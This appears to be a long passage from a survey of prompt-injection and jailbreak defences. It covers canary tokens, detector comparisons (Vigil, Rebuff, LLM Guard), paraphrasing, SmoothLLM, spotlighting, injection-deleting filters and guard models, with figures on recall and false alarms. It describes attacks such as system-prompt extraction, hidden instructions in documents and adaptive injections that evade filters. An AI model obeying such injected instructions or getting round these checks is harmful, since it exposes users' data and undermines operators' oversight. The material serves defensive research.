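Another problem with very short prompts is that GPT-2 gave no perplexity for some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", because there were no earlier tokens to predict them from. Including the earlier conversation in the calculation would help. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) similarly scores each entry in a computer log by how unexpected it is after the earlier ones.

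A perplexity filter would therefore raise more false alarms for programmers, people who make many spelling mistakes and speakers of less common languages. For example, it might flag a Finnish version of the novelist's question about poison, even though it would probably allow the same question in fluent English.

Perplexity measures how unusual a prompt's wording is, and a harmful prompt can use ordinary wording. A jailbreak written as a story or a polite set of instructions has low perplexity because its sentences are ordinary. The same is true of a plain request for help with a crime.

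### Canary tokens

Some attempts to reach restricted material leave evidence that does not depend on wording. A user may try to obtain an app's system prompt or another user's data, or to run a tool without permission. Pienaar and Anver describe an app that turns questions into database queries. In their example, a user asks for the ten users with the most points and adds a command that would also retrieve usernames and passwords.

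A canary token is a secret string added to restricted text to detect leaks. To protect a system prompt, the software adds a random string to the prompt and searches each answer for it. If the string appears, the model has almost certainly revealed restricted text. Rebuff's default token has eight hexadecimal characters, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

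Tokens can also show whose data has leaked. syphon1c's *Canary Token User Guide* describes software that gives each user a different token and raises an alert if one user's token appears in another user's answer. Vigil can also instruct the model to include a token in every answer. If the token is missing, an attacker may have overridden the instructions.

Canary tokens are also used outside AI systems. Grafana Labs, a software company, hides fake access keys among the real ones in its code repositories. During an intrusion, an alert from one of these tokens revealed where the attacker had got in. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* recommends starting an incident response immediately after such an alert.

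The absence of an alert proves much less. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, Vigil's canary check detected none of the successful attacks on the system prompt, and Rebuff's detected almost none. The model revealed its instructions but left out the token, apparently because it did not treat the token as part of them. Gakh and Bahsi improved Rebuff's check by adding an instruction to the app's system prompt that described the token as a secret and explained when to include it. Detection rose to about 72% overall, with 41% for plain requests and 94% for one type of combined attack. A search for the exact string would still miss a leak in which the model had altered the text.

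### Denied tool calls

An app can check the user's permissions before carrying out a model's request to use a tool. Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant for a colleague's salary, and the model generates a request for the payroll record. If the employee isn't allowed to read that record, the access-control software blocks the request and logs the account, the time and the record. Asking in Finnish or making several typing errors wouldn't change the result, because the software checks only the employee's permissions.

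A denial does not prove bad intent. The employee may have a new job that requires access, the model may have called the wrong tool, or a document the assistant was reading may have contained a hidden prompt injection.

Repeated denials are stronger evidence of an attempt to reach restricted data than a single denial. If a denial is ten times as likely in a session with such an attempt as in an ordinary one, and the denials are independent, each one multiplies the odds of an attempt by ten.

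| Denials in the session | Odds of an attempt | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

A system that used the probability as the session's threat score could log the first denial, run extra checks after the second, and send the session to a reviewer after the third.

Denied requests often aren't independent, though. A faulty program may request the same forbidden file hundreds of times, and multiplying the odds of an attack after each denial would soon make one look certain. It would be safer to count the different files or tools requested. Requests for payroll, medical and password records are more suspicious than 300 requests for one file.

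The same method works for other flags if the system multiplies the odds by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. A flag from a detector with 80% recall and an 8% false-positive rate would also multiply the odds by ten. The system can therefore use a perplexity flag as weak evidence about a session without refusing the prompt.

### The June 2025 comparison

Gakh and Bahsi compared the open-source tools Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard. They built a document-reading app on GPT-3.5 and wrote eleven groups of 1,000 attacks, keeping only attacks that extracted the system prompt. They also used 1,000 harmless prompts like those the app's users might send.

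All three tools also use language models to judge prompts. LLM Guard and Vigil run the same classifier, trained to recognise injections. Rebuff asks a general OpenAI model to score each prompt from 0 to 1. Vigil also compares the prompt with the answer, on the theory that an attack produces an answer unrelated to the prompt, but Gakh and Bahsi found no useful threshold for this check.

The table gives results for each complete tool and for a combination that Gakh and Bahsi designed. The last column applies Bayes' rule to traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

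| Tool | What raises an alarm | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | Trained classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Rebuff, with repairs | Any one detector | 98.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Vigil | Rules or canary alone; classifier and similarity search together | 83.8% | 0.0% | Unknown |
| Combination | Rules, similarity search or canary alone; both language models together | 98.1% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

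Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would give a precision of about 22%.

The test data contained eleven attacks for every harmless prompt, which makes some common measures misleading. Gakh and Bahsi point out that a tool that flagged every prompt would score 95.6% on F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Vigil scored only 91.2%. Gakh and Bahsi therefore used a score that gave much more weight to precision. They also chose several thresholds using the same prompts they reported results on, so the tools would probably do worse on new prompts.

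The threshold made a large difference. LLM Guard and Vigil used the same classifier, but LLM Guard had a lower fixed threshold.

| Tool | Classifier threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | 0.92 | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil | 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Vigil | 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% |

The last row has almost 90% fewer false alarms than the first, and its recall is about three percentage points lower. When Gakh and Bahsi lowered the threshold for Rebuff's language model from 0.9 to 0.752, with GPT-4o as the judge, recall rose from 63.8% to 86.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 2.1%. The older GPT-3.5 was unusable as a judge at any threshold they reported, because it flagged about half the harmless prompts.

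Gakh and Bahsi compared the methods' speed only in general terms. They found Rebuff's keyword search much slower than Vigil's pattern rules and considered it too slow for a check that caught only a third of the attacks. Their own combination of methods costs more to run because two language models process every prompt.

A language model that judges prompts can also be manipulated by them. Willison warned of this in 2022, and Gakh and Bahsi observed it when GPT-3.5 followed some attacks instead of scoring them. GPT-4o resisted those attacks but could still be manipulated through a flaw in how Rebuff inserted the user's text. Gakh and Bahsi also found that Rebuff crashed when the judge returned something other than a number. In Gakh's earlier tests, prompts that caused this crash were counted as harmless, and Rebuff's judge caught only 3.5% of one type of attack. The 2025 results for Rebuff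 were calculated as if it treated such errors as attacks.

The classifier had changed considerably since those earlier tests. Gakh's figures imply that LLM Guard's previous version caught about 70% of attacks and wrongly flagged one of 50 harmless prompts. The newer version caught nearly all the attacks in 2025 but wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt in eight. The two versions were tested on different prompts, so the change in the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

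Vigil and Rebuff were experimental, and development of both appeared to have stopped by the time of the comparison. Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, told Help Net Security that he meant the tool to show what was possible and did not expect companies to use it directly in production.

Even the best of these results would not satisfy Willison, who argued in 2022 that attackers will find a 1% gap and later wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. That standard is fair when a filter is the only protection for sensitive data, since one missed attack may be enough to steal it. Monitoring can tolerate more misses if attackers need several attempts. If a detector catches half of all attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five.

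Many attempts fail. About 2% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks worked on GPT-4o, and 19% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alon and Kamfonas argued that companies should still detect the people behind failed attacks, who may succeed later.

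## Cleaning a prompt while keeping the user's meaning, 2023 to 2026

A system can change a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it, as Jain and colleagues suggested for prompts flagged by their perplexity filter. One way is paraphrasing, where a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the main model. This usually destroys a machine-generated attack string but keeps the meaning of a harmless request. In their tests, paraphrasing every prompt made the answers about 10% worse. The filter flags one harmless prompt in ten, so paraphrasing only the flagged prompts reduces the average loss on harmless prompts to about 1%. The system also doesn't refuse harmless prompts that the filter flags by mistake.

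Blocking is even more wasteful when a prompt includes a long document. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a system that throws away a 50-page financial report because of one injected sentence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured how such blocking affects AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. One detector they tested discarded any tool output in which it found an attack. With attacks present, GPT-4o completed 56% of its tasks without the detector and 21% with it, because the discarded text often held information the agent needed.

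### Changing characters, words and tokens

The mildest change is normalisation, which standardises characters and removes invisible ones. This does not harm most prompts, but a common form of Unicode normalisation, NFKC, turns 10² into 102 and 5½ into 51⁄2, which could be dangerous in a question about a dose. Removing invisible characters can also damage Persian text, which uses one of them to stop neighbouring letters from joining. An operator can avoid both problems by running the detectors on the normalised copy and giving the model the original, but then any attack the detectors miss reaches the model unchanged.

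Paraphrasing changes the prompt much more. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt in at most 100 tokens, then gave a small open model only the rewritten version. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With attack string | With attack string, then paraphrased | Without attack string |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
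| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the effect of the attack string but kept the harmful request. Paraphrasing therefore did little to protect Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

When asked to rewrite a harmless instruction, GPT-3.5 occasionally answered it instead. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Even a competent paraphrase can omit the user's reason for asking, as when the rewriting model shortens "How does this poison act on the body? It's for my novel." to "Describe the physical effects of this poison". Rewriting may also remove the mistakes from a paragraph that the user wants proofread.

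Retokenisation changes how the software divides the text into tokens without changing any of the letters. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging characters into longer and longer pieces. Jain and colleagues skipped a random 40% of the merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They expected this to disrupt attack strings, which depend on particular combinations of tokens.

Retokenisation cut attack success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered harmful requests that contained no attack string more often (11%, up from 6%), perhaps because its safety training had used normal tokens. Its answers to harmless prompts beat a reference model's 48% of the time, down from 54%. Retokenisation therefore reduced quality about as much as paraphrasing did, but stopped far fewer attacks.

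### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that machine-made attack strings usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence works as follows:

1. The software makes several copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judging program decides which answers are jailbroken.
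4. The system takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers on the winning side.

Suppose an attack survives in 20% of altered copies. With five copies, it wins the vote only if it survives in at least three, which happens 5.8% of the time. With nine copies, it wins 2.0% of the time. But voting helps only if the attack fails in most copies. If it survives in 60% of them, a vote over five copies raises its success rate to 68%.

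Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, using more than six copies of each prompt, cut the success rate of one machine-made attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It was less effective against attacks written in ordinary sentences. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of an attack in which a model writes readable jailbreaks.

The software changes characters without locating an attack string or checking whether there is one, so it also damages the user's words. In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt altered about nine characters in the string and seven in the request. Even with 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Guessing scores 50% on that test, so Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage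 over guessing.

Robey and colleagues also tried a version that answers the original prompt if the vote comes out clean. They report no loss on an instruction-following test and similar protection against attacks. The similar protection is hard to reconcile with their description, because the vote also comes out clean when the changes have broken an attack. The model would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact.

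Using ten copies also requires generating ten answers for every prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) concluded that character changes reduce performance on ordinary prompts too much, and proposed voting over the answers to copies altered without changing their meaning.

### Marking outside material as data

When an app fetches an email or a web page, it can identify which text came from outside. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft marked the outside text and told the model never to obey instructions in it. They tried three kinds of marking. The table shows how each would change a short message, and how many attacks worked when GPT-3.5 summarised documents.

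| Marking | "Meet me at noon" becomes | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Meet me at noon | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | «Meet me at noon» | About half as many |
| Datamarking | Meet^me^at^noon | 3.1% |
| Encoding | TWVldCBtZSBhdCBub29u | 0.0% |

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them substantially because GPT-3.5 made mistakes decoding the text, but GPT-4 performed well on most of the tests with encoded text. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding for the strongest models and datamarking for the rest. They did not recommend delimiting for any model, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them.

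The attacks in this study were easy to resist. Each of the 1,000 test documents contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword, which has nothing to do with summarising. Spotlighting did worse in AgentDyn, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 27.6%. However, Li and colleagues tested only the delimiter version, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against.

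Google applied a form of datamarking to emails, inserting a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. The method is therefore similar to retokenisation, and it may not protect against attacks in every language.

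*Render Before Reading* (2026) shows the model outside text as an image. Attack success on GPT-5.4 fell from 87.5% to 3.6%, with no loss of ordinary performance. The comparison used fixed attack templates, though, and attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it.

### Finding and deleting injected instructions

Marking leaves the injection where the model can read it. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to find injected instructions and copy them out, and software then deletes the matching passage from the text. The copy often differs slightly from the original, so the search allows any characters between the words. This means it can also delete genuine text that lies between them.

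Shi and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated agents for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Without a defence, at least one of four attacks worked for 54.5% of the attacker's goals, but with GPT-4.1 as the filter, no attack worked. The filter wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs. Agents under attack completed 72% of their tasks, up from 64% without the filter, because the injections no longer distracted them. When GPT-3.5 was the filter, it wrongly flagged 11% of clean outputs, and task completion fell to 51%.

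Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to read a user's request and a text, then copy the text without any injection. An early version that didn't see the request stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it did so by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, which would include a to-do list in an email. Another early version sometimes made up an ending for a text after removing an injection, so the researchers added training examples that end abruptly.

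Wang and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. In the adaptive attack, a powerful model with information about the defence repeatedly revises the injection.

| Defence | Success of strongest fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 32.1% | 99% | 77.3% |
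| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

Deletion clearly works better than delimiters against fixed attacks, but all of these defences fail most of the time against the adaptive attack. Some of the injections that got past DataFilter were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task.

PromptArmor's loss of nine percentage points is surprising, because AgentDojo tasks average three or four steps, so a false-positive rate of 0.56% per tool output should affect only about 2% of them. Shi and colleagues had not released their code, and Wang and colleagues wrote their own version with a different instruction to the filter model, which may explain the difference. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) also found that PromptArmor was worse than a keyword filter and a small classifier at stopping models from following instructions embedded in a text.

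DataFilter also did less well when other researchers tested it. *Render Before Reading* tested it with GPT-5.4 and found that 12.5% of attacks got through and performance on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 87%.

The filters of 2026 are designed to delete less, or to rely less on a language model that an attacker could manipulate. Datta and colleagues compare each sentence of a document with the user's request, using a small model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. A sentence's score is the probability that the request implies it minus the probability that the request contradicts it, so probabilities of 0.05 and 0.75 give a score of −0.70. Ordinary facts score near 0, since "Summarise this report" neither implies nor contradicts a sales figure. The software combines this score with a second measure of contradiction, then deletes the sentences that stand out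 from the rest of the document, along with closely connected neighbours.

This brought attack success close to zero in Datta and colleagues' tests. But the software deletes the most suspicious sentence even if none stands out, so a clean document may lose one. They found that the deletions hardly affected performance on their benchmarks, but a hospital letter could lose the sentence about an allergy.

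*CausalArmor* (2026) cleans a text only if it influences the agent's next action more than the user's request does. Even this limited cleaning reduced attack success to near zero, with little delay or loss of performance.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) combines deletion with a check on the agent's actions. Fixed rules remove text that looks like an injection and keep it as evidence. Before the agent sends money or an email, other rules check whether the recipient came from the user or from a reliable field, such as an email's sender address. A language model can reconsider some refusals, but never when the recipient appears in the deleted text. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. Without the deletion step, the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. The deletion step prevented this because the deleted text contained the account number, so the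 model could not reverse the refusal.

No standard attack in the AgentDojo tests redirected an action to the attacker's target. That result is less impressive because one deletion rule matches the template the standard attack uses, but a different attack using forged chat messages also failed.

Outside text also contains instructions that the agent should follow. In AgentDyn, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defence and none with one of the detectors, which could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. Li and colleagues did not test PromptArmor or DataFilter, but a filter that deletes the login instruction would also prevent the agent from completing the task.

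### Replacing private data

Private data needs different treatment, because the text to remove is usually true and the user may need it in the answer. Software on the user's side finds names, addresses and numbers, replaces each with a placeholder, and sends the redacted prompt to the provider. It then restores the originals in the answer. Every mention of the same person must get the same placeholder, such as [PERSON_1], and different people must get different ones, so that the redacted prompt still makes clear who did what.

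Replacing a name with a placeholder is harmless in a letter. Suppose a user asks for a note thanking Maria Lindqvist for looking after a cat. The model writes the note to [PERSON_1], the software puts the name back, and the user gets the same letter they would have received without the replacement.

Suppose the user writes, "I was born on 14 March 1961. How old will I be on 1 June 2027?" If the software replaces the date of birth with [DATE_1], the model cannot work out the answer, which is 66. Replacing it with a realistic false date would be worse. Given 2 July 1958, the model would answer 68, the software would find no placeholder in the answer to correct, and the user would have no sign that the answer was wrong.

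Redaction is safe when the model only has to copy a detail from the prompt into the answer, but it fails when the model has to reason about the detail. The software can sometimes preserve the information required for that reasoning. For example, moving a birth date and a later date back by 300 days, to 18 May 1960 and 5 August 2026, still gives an age of 66, although this method can be off by a year near a birthday. A program on the user's own device could also calculate the age and send only that.

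In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) divided the work between a model on the user's machine and a stronger one run by a provider. Their best system kept answer quality high for 85.5% of real users' queries that contained personal information, with privacy leakage to the provider of 7.5%.

### Measuring what the user lost

Comparing task success before and after cleaning is the most direct measure of whether a prompt keeps its meaning, but it detects damage only to content that the test tasks need. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o's task success fell by nine percentage points with PromptArmor. On AlpacaEval2, a set of general requests, GPT-4o scored 54.0% without PromptArmor and 55.1% with it. However, only 208 of the 805 AlpacaEval2 requests include a separate text, so PromptArmor had nothing to clean in about three-quarters of them.

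An average also hides how the loss is distributed among users. A 1% drop could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one user in a hundred gets a useless one.

Another approach is to compare the cleaned prompt with the original, either by measuring the distance between their embeddings or by counting how much text is left. *Self-Study Reconsidered* uses "retention", the share of the clean characters that remain after filtering. But a small deletion can reverse the meaning. If a filter removes "not" from "Do not give the patient penicillin.", retention is still 89%. The embeddings can also be close, because both sentences are about the same thing. Checking whether each version implies the other would be safer. The model used by Datta and colleagues can do this, though it also makes mistakes.

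Human preference is closer to what operators care about, but it is expensive to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval2 uses GPT-4 to choose between two answers, and its model rankings correlate at 0.98 with rankings based on people's votes. This shows that the judge can tell good models from bad ones overall, but not that it would detect one wrong date in a fluent answer. Human raters could miss the error too, since only the user knows the intended meaning.

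Automatic judges can also mis-score the security results. Robey and colleagues found that when they changed too many characters in a prompt, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several automatic judges count such replies as successful jailbreaks.

### The objection to silent rewriting

A user who types one question and gets an answer to another has reason to feel deceived, especially if the app shows the original question above the answer. The user may blame the model for missing the point, or rely on the answer without knowing that it leaves something out.

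Deleting text from a web page can mislead the user, though it seems less troubling than deleting text the user wrote. Suppose a recruiter asks whether a job applicant has hidden any instructions in a CV. If a filter has already deleted them, the model will answer no, and the applicant will look honest.

Rewriting can also corrupt the log. In examples published by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5 added the word "deliberately" when it paraphrased a request for a script to hijack a self-driving car and make it crash, and "illegally" when it paraphrased a request about breaking into a network. Both requests were already plainly harmful, but in a borderline case, a reviewer who saw only the paraphrase would be judging the user's intent by words the user never wrote. The paraphrase would also lack the attack string, the best evidence of an attack.

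Operators can answer much of this objection by telling the user what they removed. A notice such as "We removed a hidden instruction from this page" takes one line, and a link could show the deleted text. Attackers can also learn from the notice that the filter caught them, so an operator may prefer not to say which rule it applied, but this is not a reason to omit the notice.

If the software cannot tell whether a passage is an attack or part of the request, it can ask the user. In the age calculation, the app could ask for permission to send the date of birth. Too many questions would annoy users, who would start agreeing without reading. Benchmarks give little guidance on how often to ask. The agents in AgentDyn asked for confirmation so often that Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without it, which meant the benchmark could not measure whether asking helps.

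Logging both the original and cleaned prompts, along with which software made the change, would let a reviewer see what the user wrote, what the model read, and which of the two explains a strange answer. SPILLWAY already keeps the text it deletes, but does so to check the agent's later actions.

When software changes a prompt to protect privacy, storing the original would put the removed name or date in the log. The operator can keep the redacted version in the ordinary log and the list of originals in a separate store that few people can open. If the software runs on the user's device, the list can stay there without being sent to the provider.

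## Trained guard models and the harmless prompts they block, 2023 to 2026

PromptArmor and some other cleaning tools use a general language model to find the attack. Developers train guard models specifically for this kind of judgement. A guard model reads a prompt or an answer, compares it with a policy, and returns a label or a score. Small guard models are fast and cheap enough to run on every prompt, but several early ones flagged so many harmless prompts that false alarms became the main obstacle to using them.

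### How Llama Guard works

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that existing moderation services applied one fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers. They built their own guard as follows:

1. They wrote a policy with six categories, including criminal planning, sexual content and self-harm, and described what belongs in each.
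2. They took the first prompt from each conversation in an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write answers, some helpful and some refusing.
3. Meta's red team, whose job is to test models by attacking them, labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and chose a category. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs.
4. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model, on three-quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task.

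The guard receives the policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

The guard's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as a threat score.

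Inan and colleagues also wanted the guard to follow whatever policy it received. In some training examples, they deleted the category that a prompt violated from the policy and changed the label to "safe". A wine merchant could therefore remove the category that covers alcohol without retraining the model.

The training data had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. A quarter of the self-harm prompts, about 22, were for testing, so a single error on them would change recall by more than four percentage points.

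Each category in a policy can also add false alarms. If a guard checks 11 categories and wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless prompts under each one, its overall false alarm rate is 1.1%.

### Policies that the model reads at run time

Llama Guard could accept a new policy, but Meta had trained it mainly on one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that reason about a developer's policy before they label a text, so the developer can change the rules by editing the policy. The models come without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard, had to supply one before testing them.

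*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy used with the smaller model. The policy's section on specialised advice forbids recommending medical actions without stating uncertainty or suggesting a healthcare professional, but allows general or educational information.

The larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that a model gets credit for a text only if its labels are right under every policy in the test, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 47%.

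Reasoning about a policy takes time and computing power, so checking every prompt this way can be impractical. TechInformed reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. Developers who don't want to write policies from scratch can use the ready-made ones in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

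Other recent guards are designed to offer explanations without the delay. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-Reason gives its verdict in the first token and explains it only on request, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B accepts custom policies and is small enough to run with little compute.

Flexible policies make guards harder to compare. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out that different test sets use inconsistent labelling criteria. A guard can therefore score lower for following its own policy when the test's policy is different.

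### Harmless sentences that look like attacks

A detector from the company ProtectAI labelled the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" a prompt injection. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that the detector had given almost all its attention to the word "ignore".

The researchers built a test called NotInject to measure the problem. They first used software to find words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

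The table shows how several detectors did on NotInject, on other harmless prompts, and on real injections.

| Detector | NotInject sentences allowed | Other harmless prompts allowed | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
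| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard allowed only 3 of the 339 sentences. But it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the other harmless prompts, so the suspicious words explain only part of its failure. Their effect is clearer in ProtectAI's detector, whose accuracy on harmless text fell from 86.2% to 56.6% when the words were present.

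A detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on NotInject. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing. Meta designed it to recognise harmful content, and an injection can ask for something that isn't harmful in itself.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. When they added training examples of attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, it caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but allowed 64.3% of NotInject sentences, down from 75.2%. They then gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences in the training data.

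The retrained detector, InjecGuard, allowed 87.3% of NotInject sentences and caught slightly more attacks than before. It took 15 milliseconds per prompt, while GPT-4o took almost 8 seconds for similar accuracy. Some of the gain may come from a familiar style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject from the same instructions. InjecGuard still flagged one in seven of the other harmless prompts, which is far too many for a system that blocks whatever it flags.

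### BELLS-O: 33 systems compared

By 2026, an operator could choose from dozens of guards or ask a general model whether a prompt was harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guards. They left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because outside developers cannot use them separately from Anthropic's models.

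Their main test has 1,400 prompts. It includes 100 from each of these 11 categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harm to minors
- manipulation, including scams
- hate speech
- physical harm
- self-harm
- sexual content
- invasion of privacy
- cheating, plagiarism and spam
- other illegal activities

The remaining 300 prompts are harmless everyday requests. The researchers wrote roughly a third of them and took the rest from an existing dataset. The harmful prompts came from the researchers, older datasets and a language model.

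In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than the other models. A modified Mistral model had written the artificial prompts. After the researchers had another model reword them, the small model's recall fell to 94%, apparently because it had been detecting the related model's style.

The general models received a minimal instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The table shows results for some of the 24 systems tested, averaged over five runs, with costs converted to cents per 1,000 prompts.

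| System | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay (seconds) | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 13¢ |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 6¢ |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | 3¢ |
| Lakera Guard | Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | 49¢ |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 8¢ |
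| OpenAI moderation | Guard | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | 5¢ |

The best guards and the best general models caught about the same share of harmful prompts, but the typical guard was about five times as fast. Cost depended more on how the operator ran the model than on whether it was a guard or a general model. Processing prompts in batches reduced the cost of Qwen3Guard from 13 cents per 1,000 prompts to less than half a cent. For a provider that receives 10 million prompts a day, batching would reduce the daily cost from about $1,290 to about $43. GPT-5.2 would cost about $4,900 a day for the same number of prompts.

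The results also depended on settings. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", which its strict mode counts as harmful. When Waibl and colleagues counted that label as harmless, the model's recall fell to 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of only 74.0% with a minimal instruction, but its overall accuracy was ten percentage points higher with a longer one, so the results with the minimal instruction understate what it can do.

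The low false-positive rates in the table come from only 300 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's true rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Waibl and colleagues also excluded borderline prompts, so the rates apply only to plainly harmless requests and not to ones like a novelist's question about poison.

Some systems detected harmful answers much better than harmful prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of the harmful prompts and 92.1% of the harmful answers, with no false alarms on either set. Instructions for hurting someone are less ambiguous than a question.

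Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreaks and prompt injections separately.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | Injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

PIGuard, originally named InjecGuard, did very well on injections but wrongly flagged more than half the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests. In those tests, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general models. The general models had poor recall on injections, perhaps partly because their instruction was about harm and did not mention injections.

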